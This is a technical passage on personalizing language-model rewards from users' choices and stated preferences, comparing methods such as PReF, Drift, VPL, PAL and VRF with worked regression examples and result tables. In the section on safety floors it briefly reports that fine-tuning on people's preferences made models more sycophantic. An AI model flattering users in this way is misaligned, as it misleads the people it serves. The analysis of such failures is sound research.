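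Chen and colleagues compared users' survey answers with their ratings of 29,347 responses. They computed a text feature to stand for each surveyed attribute, such as the number of cautionary phrases for safety, or the density of numbers and names for factuality. They then checked whether people who cared more about an attribute also rewarded its feature more. One standard deviation more in stated importance raised the credit for the feature by 0.08 points on the 100-point scale, which is indistinguishable from zero. Length, which the survey hadn't asked about, had the strongest link to ratings. An increase of one standard deviation in length went with 5.56 extra points.

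Most of the features didn't measure what people meant, which weakens this as evidence against stated weights. Cautionary phrases, for example, had almost no relation to whether participants found a response safe. When Chen and colleagues replaced each feature with other participants' opinions of the model that wrote the response, the figure rose from 0.08 to 0.93. People who valued an attribute did favour models that others found strong on it. Some of the improvement may come from averaging, since the mean of many opinions is less noisy than a count in one text. Even so, the scorers cause part of the gap between what people say they value and what they pick. An accurate weight on "safety" is useless to a decoding-time method that multiplies it by a count of disclaimers.

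Participants' concrete requests predicted how they valued length better than their abstract priorities did. Those who asked for shorter answers in their written feedback gave less credit for length in other conversations, and this held when Chen and colleagues counted only earlier requests. Participants' relative priorities among the seven attributes added no detectable information about how much credit they gave for length. A question like "How long should answers be?" is therefore probably more useful than "How important is it that answers are informative?"

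The practical gains were tiny, though, with about six conversations per person. A model with no personal information ordered 65.8% of response pairs correctly. Adding feedback from a person's other conversations raised this by 0.13 percentage points, and adding the slider ratings brought no detectable improvement. Weights fitted to the person's own other ratings didn't help either.

### Written wishes against observed choices

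Shenfeld and colleagues report a much larger advantage for inference. They generated responses for PRISM users with either the participant's own written system prompt or weights that PReF inferred from a few choices, and compared both with unpersonalized responses. Responses based on the written prompts won 61.9% of the time. Those based on inferred weights won 76.7% of the time after 5 choices and 80.2% after 10.

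A language model judged these responses, and no PRISM participant read any of them. The 5 or 10 answers also came from participants simulated by GPT-4o, whose profiles included the written prompt, slider ratings, demographics and a statement of personal values. The simulated choices could therefore reveal anything in the profile, of which the written prompt was only one part. The real participants had also written their prompts as general principles, with no chance to try them on a model and revise them. The test therefore shows that PReF can learn what a simulated user rewards, but it is weak evidence that real people's instructions guide a model less well than their choices do.

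Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared written instructions with observed choices as ways to convey preferences, although the choices were between gambles. In the experiment, 267 adults in the United States chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. With those choices on screen, they then wrote instructions for an AI that would choose on their behalf. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 74% of their later choices when given the earlier ones and 71% when given the instructions. It needed only two of the earlier choices to predict as accurately as it did from the instructions.

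Instructions written by an AI predicted about as well as the choice data, which suggests that instructions can contain the necessary information but people find it hard to supply. About half of the participants did better through choices, a quarter through instructions, and the rest did equally well with both. Participants weren't reliably better than chance at picking the method that worked better for them, so an operator can't rely on users to decide.

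All of these tests judge a statement by how well it predicts choices, which is arguably the wrong standard. Suppose someone writes "don't soften criticism" and then keeps picking the gentler answer. Those choices may predict the next one better than the statement does, but the statement is an instruction, and a system that overrides it has disobeyed the user. People can also reread what they wrote and withdraw it, which they can't do with a hidden estimate. And choices may reflect impulses that the user wouldn't endorse.

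Users seem to care about being asked. The 530 PRISM participants who returned for PRISM-X favoured methods that elicit preferences explicitly over methods that infer them from demographics, chat history or psychological profiles. Kirk and colleagues count judging responses as explicit, so inferring weights from a short series of comparisons would also qualify. The finding is therefore evidence more against profiling users without asking them than against inferring weights.

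Ellis and Huang found that Claude was more likely than GPT-5.4 to follow the instructions when the instructions and the past choices pointed to different lotteries. An operator who supplies both without saying which takes priority leaves that decision to the model.

The argument from authority works best for specific instructions such as "Never use bullet points", which is an order in a way that setting a creativity slider to 85 hardly is. An operator could treat specific instructions as rules and slider values as a first guess that the user's later choices can revise. The fit that estimates the weights would then penalize $\|w_u - w_0\|^2$ instead of $\|w_u\|^2$, where $w_0$ holds the stated weights after standardization. With few choices, the estimate stays close to the stated weights, and with many it moves towards what the user picks.

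### Which dimensions a user may turn down

Nothing so far prevents a user from setting the weight on harmlessness to zero or below. This is plausible because Shenfeld and colleagues describe work that treats harmlessness as one reward in a weighted sum, and later methods that give each user a different combination of rewards.

In the PRISM paper, Kirk and colleagues ask whether there are limits to "legitimate" human feedback and give two reasons to think so. A preference can work against the person who holds it, as when people want a humanlike model despite evidence of harm. It can also conflict with other people's interests. The second reason seems the stronger argument for a fixed limit, because a weight vector reflects only one user's preferences, and other people whom an answer might hurt have no say in it. A limit that protects users from their own preferences needs more justification,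 at least for competent adults.

There is also a case for giving users control. Some PRISM participants objected to existing safety measures and asked for a model that is "not censored"; one wrote that "AI is a tool". Participants' ratings of safety's importance varied more than their ratings of any other attribute except reflecting the user's values. Whoever sets a fixed limit imposes a view of what counts as harm, which users may reasonably reject. The immunologist in the vaccine example doesn't need a reminder to consult a doctor, and nobody is worse off if the model omits it.

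Much of this disagreement arises because one dimension covers two things. A single harmlessness score may reward both medical disclaimers and refusals to help with an attack on someone. If those are separate dimensions, the immunologist can put less weight on disclaimers without changing the weight on refusals.

A weight is the wrong tool for protecting whatever the operator decides to protect, because a weighted sum lets a high score on one dimension make up for a low score on another. Suppose a dangerous answer scores 8 on helpfulness and −3 on harmlessness, and a safe one scores 3 and 1. With equal weights, the dangerous answer wins by 5 to 4. If the operator fixes the harmlessness weight at 2, the safe answer wins by 5 to 2. But fixing one weight doesn't help much when the user can still change the others. If the user raises the helpfulness weight to 3, the dangerous answer wins again,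 by 18 to 11.

A *floor* applies to the score itself:

$$\max_y\; w_u\cdot\phi(x,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \phi_{\text{harmless}}(x,y)\ge c.$$

Setting $c=0$ excludes the dangerous answer whatever the weights. In best-of-N, the system discards every candidate below the floor and ranks the rest by the user's reward. If none remain, it can generate more or refuse. A floor is harder to apply token by token, because judging the harmlessness of an unfinished answer partly means guessing how it will end.

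Requiring harmlessness to be high enough on average is much weaker than requiring it of every answer, because individual answers can still fall far below the required average. Under the KL-regularized objective, optimizing with the average requirement amounts to adding harmlessness to the reward, with a weight just large enough to reach that average.

Even a minimum score for each answer is only as reliable as the scorer. If dangerous answers also tend to score well on what the user wants, ranking the answers that pass will favour any that the scorer wrongly let through. Refusing to give an attribute any weight offers even less protection. An operator using Drift can do this for sycophancy, but flattery may still enter through a correlated attribute such as "emotional". PRISM-X supports this concern by showing that fine-tuning on people's preferences made models more sycophantic, although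 no one had set a weight on flattery. To keep flattery out, an operator would have to score it directly and set a maximum.

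## Estimating weights from a user's choices

A user who doesn't want to set sliders can still pick the better of two answers, and the system can estimate weights from those choices. Learning the dimensions was hard because the features and everyone's weights were both unknown. Once the dimensions are fixed, only one user's weights are unknown, and estimating them is a routine calculation. But ten or twenty choices contain little information, so the estimate can be far from the user's real weights even when the calculation has exactly one solution.

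### Logistic regression on score differences

For each comparison $i$, let $d_i$ be the chosen response's scores minus the rejected response's scores. The Bradley-Terry model gives the choice that the user made a probability of $\sigma(w\cdot d_i)$. The system looks for the weights that maximize

$$L(w)=\sum_i \log\sigma(w\cdot d_i)-\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2.$$

This is logistic regression with an L2 penalty. The log-probabilities never curve upwards as $w$ changes, and the penalty curves downwards in every direction. Their sum therefore has a single peak, which any standard optimizer will find from any starting point. PReF estimates a new user's weights in this way. (The formula that Shenfeld and colleagues print adds the penalty instead of subtracting it. This must be a slip, because maximizing that version would make the weights infinite.)

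The penalty matters a great deal when there are few answers. If some weight vector predicts every choice correctly, doubling it makes those choices even more probable, so without a penalty the weights would grow indefinitely. The penalty also gives a user who hasn't answered anything weights of zero, which leaves the frozen model's output unchanged.

At the peak, the slope of $L$ is zero, which gives

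$$w=\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_i\big(1-\sigma(w\cdot d_i)\big)\,d_i.$$

The weights are thus a sum of the differences, and a choice counts for more if the fitted weights make it look surprising.

Suppose there are two dimensions, conciseness and formality, and $\lambda=1$. A user first picks the more concise of two equally formal answers, a difference of (1, 0). The user then picks the less formal of two equally concise answers, a difference of (0, −1), and finally an answer that is both more concise and more formal than the alternative, a difference of (1, 1). The fitted weights are about (0.69, −0.11). With these weights, the three choices have probabilities of 67%, 53% and 64%, and putting those probabilities into the formula returns the same weights: 0.33 + 0.36 = 0.69 for conciseness and −0.47 + 0.36 = −0.11 for formality.

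Suppose the user sees another pair like the second one and picks the more formal answer. This adds (0, 1), and the weights become about (0.64, 0.20). This one inconsistent choice flips the sign on formality, so a system that was making answers slightly less formal will now make them more formal. The two contradictory choices favour neither direction, so the positive sign comes entirely from the third comparison, where the user may have cared only about conciseness. The contradictory choices do reduce the weight on formality, which would be 0.29 without them.

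### Drift's closed form

Kim and colleagues avoid the optimization altogether. They start from the same Bradley-Terry probability and observe that it rises with $w\cdot d$, so making a choice as probable as possible means making $w\cdot d$ as large as possible. They then add up this quantity over all the comparisons and fix the length of $w$ at one, since it could otherwise grow without limit:

$$\max_{\|w\|=1}\; w\cdot\sum_i d_i \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad w=\frac{\sum_i d_i}{\big\|\sum_i d_i\big\|}.$$

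A vector of length one has the largest dot product with a given vector when both point the same way, so the solution is to add up the differences and scale the sum to length one.

The argument is exact for one comparison but not for several. The logarithm of $\sigma$ flattens out once the weights predict a choice well, so improving that prediction further adds little to the logistic regression objective, while Drift's sum keeps growing. Drift in effect replaces the factors $1-\sigma(w\cdot d_i)$ in the formula for the peak with a constant. Logistic regression behaves like this only when the penalty is strong enough to keep every predicted probability near 50%.

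The table compares the two methods on the example data.

| Choices | Logistic regression | Logistic regression, scaled to length one | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three | (0.69, −0.11) | (0.99, −0.16) | (1, 0) |
| All four | (0.64, 0.20) | (0.96, 0.30) | (0.89, 0.45) |

In Drift's sum, the two contradictory choices cancel, as if the user had never seen either pair. In logistic regression, they are evidence that formality doesn't matter much to this person.

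Drift's weights also don't reflect how consistently the user chooses. Suppose the two answers in each of ten pairs differ only by one unit of conciseness. Logistic regression gives a weight of 1.63 for a user who picks the more concise answer every time and 0.29 for a user who picks it six times out of ten. Drift gives both users a weight of 1, so at the same guidance strength, the nearly indifferent user will get answers as concise as the other user's.

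Correlated dimensions cause a different error. Suppose a user cares only about plain wording, and plain answers are usually short. In eight pairs the user picks an answer that is plainer and shorter, and in two pairs one that is plainer but longer. The differences add up to 10 for plain wording and 6 for conciseness, so Drift's weight on conciseness is 60% of its weight on plain wording. Logistic regression with $\lambda=1$ gives a ratio of 31%. With ten times as many choices in the same proportions, its ratio falls to 17%, because the pairs in which the two qualities conflict gain influence. Drift's ratio stays at 60% however many choices are added in those proportions.

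The scale of the scores matters too. If a developer multiplies an attribute's scores by ten, logistic regression can compensate with a weight one tenth as large, apart from the effect of the penalty. Drift's weight instead grows tenfold and multiplies scores that are also ten times larger, so the attribute's contribution grows a hundredfold relative to the others. Drift therefore gives extra influence to attributes whose prompts strongly change the small model's probabilities.

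Drift's averages are crude but stable, and stability matters a lot when there are 41 attributes and 40 examples. Kim and colleagues compared their formula with logistic regression for one PRISM participant and found the regression unstable and less accurate when data were scarce. However, their regression labelled each chosen response 1 and each rejected response 0, then predicted the labels of single responses. They blame the instability on these absolute labels, since a response that wins one comparison might lose another. The regression on differences doesn't have this problem, and it could well do better than Drift with a suitable penalty.

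The closed form takes little compute, but the small model must score the responses first. With 50 comparisons, two responses in each, and 42 prompts (41 attributes and the base prompt), it has to score text 4,200 times. After that, the system can update the weights by adding each new difference to the running sum.

### How well Drift predicts choices

Kim and colleagues tested Drift mainly on Perspective, their dataset of ten personas whose choices GPT-4 supplied. It averages 7,645 examples per persona, which let them compare Drift with reward models trained separately for each persona. Reward models with one or two billion parameters stayed below 60% accuracy when they had fewer than 500 examples, and Drift did better with 50 examples than they did with 500. Drift's accuracy rose quickly up to 100 examples and then levelled off, as one would expect from its formula, because an average settles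 quickly and more data can't correct errors from correlated or missing attributes. Reward models trained on a persona's full data reached about 80%, or over 85% with eight billion parameters.

The Drift paper's PRISM experiment fitted weights for six participants, using 10 to 40 choices from each. The trained reward models performed almost at chance, and Drift clearly did better. The best-known figure, about 70% accuracy from 50 examples, comes from one of these participants. Few of this person's choices can have been left for testing, since the paper says in one place that each of the six had more than 50 pairs and in another that no PRISM user has more than 50. With 20 test pairs, for example, an accuracy of 70% would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points. The result is still encouraging compared with another test in the paper, in which GPT-4 Turbo read PRISM users' self-descriptions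 and stated preferences and correctly predicted about 57% of their choices.

### Encoding the answers into a latent vector

A system can train a network to turn a user's choices into a representation of that user, instead of fitting weights for each new user. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called VPL. A language model turns each response, together with its prompt, into an embedding. For each comparison, a small network combines the embeddings of the two responses with the user's choice, and an attention layer then merges the results for all of the user's comparisons. The output is the mean and variance of a normal distribution over a *latent vector* $z$, a short list of numbers that describes the user. A reward network scores a new response from its embedding and a $z$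 drawn from this distribution.

Training has to teach the encoder what to put into $z$, since nobody supplies the right answer. Calculating the exact probability of a choice would mean averaging over every possible $z$, which is infeasible, so VPL maximizes a lower bound on its logarithm:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid C_u)}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+,z)-r(x,y^-,z)\big)\big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid C_u)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

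Here $C_u$ is the user's set of past comparisons, $q$ is the encoder's distribution, and $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the chosen and rejected responses. The expectation is high when $z$ helps predict the user's choices. The KL term penalizes any departure from $p(z)$, which is the same for all users, and this discourages the encoder from memorizing each user separately.

The reward network can combine the latent vector with the response in any way it has learned, so the vector isn't a list of preference weights. It can express a conditional taste such as "formal, but only when the answer is long", but nobody can read its numbers or correct one by hand. Poddar and colleagues also found that the size of the rewards varied enormously from one $z$ to another. Choices constrain this size poorly, since a reward gap of 5 already predicts a choice with 99% confidence and a gap of 50 fits hardly any better.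 In decoding, though, a user whose rewards are ten times larger gets ten times the steering. To fix this, Poddar and colleagues replace a response's reward with the average probability that the user would prefer it to other responses in the data, which always lies between 0 and 1.

VPL predicted 74.8% of choices in a test with two simulated users, one of whom always picked the more helpful answer and the other the more honest one. A reward model shared by both users predicted 49.8%. With four such users, the figures were 61.5% and 53.5%. Poddar and colleagues had removed the pairs on which all the users agreed, so the shared model had little chance of succeeding. With two users, VPL's encoder also only had to identify which of two known types a user was, which is much easier than describing a user of an unfamiliar type.

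### Measuring distance from an ideal point

A weighted sum doesn't easily capture a preference for a moderate amount of something. If the weight on length is positive, the longest of several otherwise equal answers scores highest. The *ideal point model*, proposed by the psychologist Clyde Coombs, instead places each person at a point in the same space as the options and assumes that people prefer the options closest to them. Someone whose ideal length is 150 words would prefer an answer of that length to one of 50 or 500 words.

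Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, apply this to language models. A small network $f$ maps each prompt and response to a point, and the reward falls with the squared distance from the user's ideal point $a_u$. Expanding the square shows how close this is to a weighted sum:

$$-\|f(x,y)-a_u\|^2 = 2a_u\cdot f(x,y)-\|f(x,y)\|^2-\|a_u\|^2.$$

The last term is the same for every response, so it cancels in a comparison. The rest is a weighted sum with $2a_u$ as the preference weights, plus one more dimension, $-\|f\|^2$, that has the same weight for every user.

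PAL restricts each user's ideal point to a mixture of a few learned prototypes, with non-negative shares that add up to one. For a new user, it keeps the network and the prototypes fixed and fits only the shares. Before the user has given any answers, it can use the average of the users in the training data. In a test with simulated users who each had one main interest, such as art or mathematics, Chen and colleagues found that more prototypes required more answers from each new user. On real people's judgments of Reddit summaries, the number of prototypes hardly mattered. Accuracy was 59.3% with one prototype, which means no personalization, and 59.7% with five. The researchers suspect that the annotators' strict guidelines had removed most personal differences from the data.

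Shenfeld and colleagues compared PReF with both methods on Attributes, their dataset of simulated users with two traits each.

| Method | 5 answers | 10 answers | 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| VPL | 78% | 80% | 80% |
| PAL | 56% | 59% | 61% |

The paper's caption calls these figures win rates over the unpersonalized model's responses, but the text describes them as AUC-ROC, a measure of how well the predicted preferences separate the two possible choices, where guessing scores 50%. Either way, the margins of error are about two points, so PReF and VPL are roughly tied after five answers and PReF is ahead after that. Shenfeld and colleagues conclude that VPL has difficulty using many examples. This seems plausible because logistic regression uses any number of answers in the same way, while an encoder has to learn how to use long histories. But the test also suits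 PReF, because the preferences of a simulated user who wants "concise" and "polite" responses are almost exactly a weighted sum of two dimensions.

### What a few answers leave open

In the worked example, the first fit gave formality a weight of −0.11, which looks like a mild dislike. To see how little this means, read the penalty as a prior belief that each weight comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $1/\lambda$. After the user's answers, the remaining uncertainty is roughly normal too, with covariance $H^{-1}$, where

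$$H=\sum_i\sigma'(w\cdot d_i)\,d_i d_i^{\top}+\lambda I,\qquad \sigma'(z)=\sigma(z)\big(1-\sigma(z)\big).$$

PReF uses the same matrix to choose its questions. Before any answers, each weight in the example has a standard deviation of 1. After three answers, the standard deviation for formality is still 0.83, and there is a 45% chance that the user likes formality. The contradictory fourth answer raises that chance to 60%. The estimate changes sign even though the evidence has changed only a little, so an operator who looks only at the estimate would see an apparent reversal of taste.

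Uncertainty falls slowly as the user answers more comparisons. Since $\sigma'$ is at most 1/4, each comparison adds at most a quarter of its squared difference to $H$. If every pair differs by one unit on a single dimension, the weight's standard deviation is still at least 0.41 after 20 answers and 0.20 after 100. PReF can do well with 10 or 20 answers if users' weights are large compared with these errors, or if the pairs differ by much more than one unit. Simulated users with two strong, constant traits probably meet the first condition better than most people do. Still, in one encouraging test with real users, 28 volunteers made 15 comparisons each and then preferred PReF's responses to GPT-4o's standard ones 67% of the time.

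Ignoring the uncertainty also makes predictions too confident. Suppose a new pair differs by two units of conciseness. The fitted weight of 0.69 gives the concise answer an 80% chance. If $w\cdot d$ has mean $m$ and variance $s^2$, the average probability over all plausible weights is approximately

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}}\right),$$

which comes to 72% here. The correction never changes which answer is more likely to win, because it divides $m$ by a positive number. It matters for how strongly the system should act on its estimate. Penalized regression already has some caution built in, as a user with few answers gets small weights and therefore little steering. Drift loses this when it scales the weights to length one.

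### Variational Reward Factorization

In April 2026, Lee and colleagues published Variational Reward Factorization (VRF), a method built around uncertainty. They object that PReF and LoRe reduce each user to a single weight vector, however little is known about the person, and estimate each new user in isolation, although many people share similar tastes.

VRF starts with an encoder, as VPL does. For each past comparison, it takes a language model's internal representations of the two responses, and a small network turns their average and their difference into a normal distribution with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$. It then multiplies the distributions together:

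$$\mu_u=\frac{\sum_i \mu_i/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2},\qquad \sigma_u^2=\frac{1}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}.$$

A comparison with a small variance counts for more, and every further comparison makes the user's distribution narrower. For example, two comparisons with means of 1 and −1 and variances of 0.25 and 1 combine into a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.2. The combined variance would be the same if both means were 1, so contradictory answers don't by themselves widen the distribution. Lee and colleagues present a user with scattered tastes as a case of higher uncertainty, but that user's wider distribution must come from the variances the network assigned to the separate comparisons.

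Each reward dimension also has a normal distribution in the same space. VRF measures how far the user's distribution is from that of dimension $k$ with the squared Wasserstein distance, which here is the squared distance between the means plus the squared distance between the standard deviations, divided by the number of coordinates. It converts the distances into weights with a softmax:

$$w_{u,k}=\frac{\exp(-W_{u,k}^2/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(-W_{u,j}^2/\tau)}.$$

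Closer dimensions get larger weights, and the weights are positive and add up to one. The user's uncertainty affects the weights only if some dimensions have wider distributions than others. If all the distributions were equally wide, $\sigma_u$ would add the same amount to every distance and cancel out.

VRF also accounts for uncertainty when it predicts a choice. Let $\Delta\phi_k$ be the difference between two responses' scores on dimension $k$. VRF takes the weighted mean of these differences as $m$ and their weighted variance as $s^2$, then uses both in the corrected probability above. Suppose a user weights two dimensions equally. If the first response scores 1 higher on both, the variance is zero and its predicted chance of being chosen is 73%. If it scores 3 higher on one and 1 lower on the other, the mean is still 1, but the variance is 4 and the chance falls to 65%. During training,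 this reduces the influence of pairs for which a user's dimensions favour different responses.

However, this variance measures conflict between dimensions, not uncertainty about the user. Someone who has shown in a thousand choices that they value warmth and brevity equally will have the same weights, and so the same variance, as someone whose preferences are still unknown. VRF also scores candidates for a new response with the ordinary weighted sum, so it doesn't automatically steer more gently when a user's profile is uncertain.

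Lee and colleagues compared VRF with earlier methods on three datasets. The table shows the accuracy for new users. Its PersonalLLM results are from the setting in which the simulated users differ most.

| Method | PersonalLLM, 9 answers | Reddit summaries, 50 answers | PRISM, about 10 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared reward | 90.5% | 60.4% | 60.2% |
| VPL | 86.9% | 56.7% | 58.8% |
| PAL | 89.3% | 60.6% | 60.8% |
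| LoRe | 88.6% | 61.0% | 59.7% |
| VRF | 95.1% | 62.4% | 61.6% |

VRF's advantage is substantial for simulated users but small for real people. On PRISM, it scores 1.4 points above no personalization and 0.8 points above PAL, with results varying by 0.5 to 0.9 points between runs. Its lead over PAL is largest, at 1.9 points, when new PRISM users supply only one comparison, which fits the idea that information from other users helps most when a person has supplied very little.

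VPL did worse than no personalization on all three datasets, although it did well on Attributes. One possible cause is *posterior collapse*, in which the encoder gives nearly the same distribution for every user. With few answers per person, $z$ may improve the predictions so little that training reaches a lower loss by avoiding the KL penalty. Lee and colleagues mention this as a weakness of VPL when feedback is sparse, but they don't use it to explain these results. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a reward network that gives $z$ more influence when the user's preferences are clear and less when they are uncertain.

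It isn't clear which part of VRF accounts for its accuracy. When Lee and colleagues replaced the multiplication of distributions with a plain average, accuracy across old and new users fell by only 0.7 points on PRISM and 0.4 on PersonalLLM. Removing the variance correction from training lowered PRISM accuracy from 61.8% to 58.2%, below the shared reward's 60.1%.

On PRISM, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 8.4 points with the shared reward to 2.7 with VRF, but on the larger Reddit set it rose slightly, from 11.6 to 12.2. Part of the improvement on PRISM might be possible without personalization, since dividing all the shared reward's scores by one suitable constant is a common way to reduce overconfidence. Lee and colleagues compared VRF only with the shared reward without this correction.

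Each method also picked the best of eight generated responses, and a language model that saw the user's PRISM profile preferred VRF's picks. But the eight responses followed eight styles named after VRF's own dimensions, which may have helped VRF.

VRF has a clearer advantage in speed. Once the language model has read a user's past comparisons, VRF computes the weights in 0.6 milliseconds, while PAL, LoRe and PReF take 83 to 114 milliseconds to optimize them. One person wouldn't notice the difference, but for a million users the computation would take about 10 minutes with VRF and 23 to 32 hours with the other methods.

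### Positive shares or signed weights

PAL, LoRe and VRF restrict a user's weights to non-negative shares that add up to one, while PReF and Drift allow negative weights. Refitting the worked example with shares gives 1 for conciseness and 0 for formality after three choices, and the contradictory fourth choice leaves both unchanged. The estimate is much steadier, and it needs no penalty because shares can't grow without limit. But a share can't go below 0, so the fit can't distinguish a user who dislikes formality from one who doesn't care. The third comparison has no influence, because an answer that is better by 1 on both dimensions is better by 1 in total, whatever the shares.

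Shares also fix the overall strength of a user's preferences. A weighted average of scores always lies between the lowest and highest scores, so the reward can't exceed the highest score, however strong the user's preferences are. With signed weights, the length of the weight vector can represent that strength.

A learned basis can make up for these limits by including opposed dimensions, but Drift's named attributes mostly lack opposites. One PRISM participant's choices counted against "old-fashioned" and "proverb", and a method limited to positive shares could only have ignored those attributes.

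The two approaches also differ in what they assume about a user who has given little feedback. A penalty on $\|w\|^2$ pulls the weights towards zero, which discards even the preferences that nearly everyone shares. This may partly explain why PReF did worse than a shared reward for new users on PersonalLLM. The fit can avoid this without using shares. It can start from the average weights of earlier users, just as it can start from a user's stated weights, with a penalty on the distance from that average. The problem still has a single optimum. None of the methods that Lee and colleagues compared with VRF uses this penalty, so this much simpler change may provide some of VRF's advantage for new users.

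The published comparisons don't show whether positive or signed weights suit people better, because each dataset's simulated users were built with a structure that matches one kind. PAL and LoRe beat PReF for new users on PersonalLLM, where each user is a mixture with positive weights. PReF beat PAL by more than 20 points on Attributes, where each user is given one trait from each of two opposed pairs, much as signed weights would do.

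## Choosing which comparisons to show the user

Every comparison takes the user time. In *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) ran sessions with 960 crowdworkers that averaged 7.5 minutes. Each session had 13 or 23 judgments, so a judgment took roughly 25 seconds, including time spent on instructions. Half of the workers chose only between short dinner suggestions, and two full answers to the vaccine question would take longer to read. *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (2026) lists fatigue, privacy and expense as reasons a system can ask only a few questions.

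Many comparisons also reveal little. A model's answers to the same prompt are often nearly the same. In one example from Pădurean and colleagues, GPT-4o's ten plain answers to "What should I cook for dinner tonight?" include two that are identical and a third that only adds mashed potatoes. If two answers have equal scores on every dimension, a choice between them can't change the weights. A predictable choice doesn't help much either. When the fitted weights already give one answer a 95% chance of being chosen, the user's choice carries only about a fifth as much information as it would if both answers were equally likely to be chosen.

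Which comparisons are worth showing depends on what the system is meant to learn. PReF estimates the user's weights so that it can use them on any later prompt. UserAlign, the method from Pădurean and colleagues, looks only for the best available answer to the current prompt. T-POP learns from pairs of answers to the user's own prompts as it generates those answers.

### PReF: asking about the least-known direction

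PReF chooses its questions with the matrix $H=\sum_i\sigma'(w\cdot d_i)\,d_i d_i^{\top}+\lambda I$, the Hessian (matrix of second derivatives) of the penalized logistic regression loss, whose inverse approximates the remaining uncertainty about the weights. For a new pair with difference $d$, PReF asks how far the true reward gap could be from the predicted one if the true weights $w'$ can lie anywhere in a confidence set $C$ around the estimate:

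$$U(d)=\max_{w'\in C}\,|w'\cdot d-w\cdot d|=\zeta\,\sqrt{d^{\top}H^{-1}d}.$$

The factor $\zeta$ sets the size of the confidence set. The square root is roughly the standard deviation of the predicted reward gap, and PReF shows the user the pair for which this standard deviation is largest.

Suppose a user has compared ten random pairs in which the more concise answer was also the more casual one, each time by one unit, so every difference was (1, −1) on conciseness and formality. The user picked the concise, casual answer five times and the long, formal one five times. With $\lambda=1$, the fitted weights are zero and

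$$H=\begin{pmatrix}3.5&-2.5\\-2.5&3.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad H^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}0.58&0.42\\0.42&0.58\end{pmatrix}.$$

After the user has answered ten comparisons of the same kind, another pair of that kind has an uncertainty of 0.58. A pair with difference (1, 1), in which one answer is both more concise and more formal, still has its initial uncertainty of 1.41, because the ten comparisons contain no information about it. One answer to a question of this new kind lowers its uncertainty from 1.41 to 1.18, while an eleventh answer of the old kind would only lower the uncertainty for that kind from 0.58 to 0.56.

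Lengthening a difference always increases its uncertainty, so Shenfeld and colleagues assume a maximum length of one. Among all differences of that length, the most uncertain is $\nu$, the eigenvector of $H^{-1}$ with the largest eigenvalue. Here, $\nu$ is (0.71, 0.71). PReF can create such a pair by steering the frozen model to write one answer with scores close to $\nu/2$ and another with scores close to $-\nu/2$. In the example, the user would see a short, formal answer beside a long, casual one.

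In tests with simulated users, 15 questions chosen this way predicted preferences as well as more than 40 random ones. At 25 seconds a question, that would save a person over ten minutes. The volunteer study didn't test this, because no volunteers answered random questions for comparison.

The rule's theoretical guarantee is also weak. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that the true weights lie inside the confidence set with high probability, but their factor $\zeta$ grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With six dimensions, the exponential alone is about 400. The proof in their appendix suggests that $\zeta$ is even larger, because its exponent also grows with the logarithm of the number of answers. The size of $\zeta$ doesn't affect which comparison PReF shows, since it multiplies the uncertainty of every pair equally. But it makes the confidence set too wide for an operator to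 use in deciding when to stop asking.

PReF can choose a less informative comparison because $U(d)$ ignores how predictable the user's choice is. Suppose the fitted weights put one response ahead by 4 in the first pair, with a standard deviation of 1, and predict a tie in the second, with a standard deviation of 0.9. PReF would show the first pair because its standard deviation is larger, even though the user has about a 97% chance of picking the favoured response. The second pair would probably reveal several times as much about the user's preferences.

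PReF also starts every user from the same $\lambda I$, which treats all directions as equally unknown, although people's preferences tend to be correlated. CAPE, the method in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026), learns these correlations from earlier users' complete profiles, so an answer about one preference also updates its predictions for others it never asks about. Its predictions matched 80.8% of users' true preferences, compared with 68.5% for a questioner trained with reinforcement learning, which needed at least 2.5 times as many interactions. PReF could use the same idea by replacing $\lambda I$ with the inverse covariance of earlier users' weights.

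### UserAlign: finding the best answer to one prompt

UserAlign treats the problem as *best-arm identification*, named after slot machines, or one-armed bandits, where a gambler can learn how well a machine pays only by playing it. Only the final recommendation counts, no matter how bad the options tried along the way were. Here the arms are 20 candidate answers to the user's prompt, all written by GPT-4o. It writes half of them directly from the prompt. For the other half, it first lists interests a user might have, then writes an answer for each.

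UserAlign describes each answer with 64 numbers from an existing text-embedding model and assumes that the user's reward is a weighted sum of them. It keeps a set $\mathcal W$ of weight vectors that the user might have, initially all those up to a certain length. Each choice removes the vectors that would have given the rejected answer the higher reward. At each step, the system fits weights to the choices so far and takes the answer they rank highest, $\hat y$, as the current favourite. It then looks for the challenger $y'$ that could beat the favourite by the most under any weights still in the set:

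$$B=\max_{y',\;w\in\mathcal W}\; w\cdot\big(\phi(x,y')-\phi(x,\hat y)\big).$$

If $B$ is no larger than a threshold $\epsilon$, the system returns the favourite. Otherwise the user compares the favourite with the challenger.

Pădurean and colleagues illustrate the method with meals scored on how spicy and how plant-based they are. The four dishes below are invented, and the last column gives the rewards for a user with weights of (2, −1).

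| Dish | Spicy | Plant-based | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spicy vegetable curry | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Spicy chicken | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.9 |
| Mild vegetable soup | −0.3 | 0.3 | −0.9 |
| Mild chicken | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

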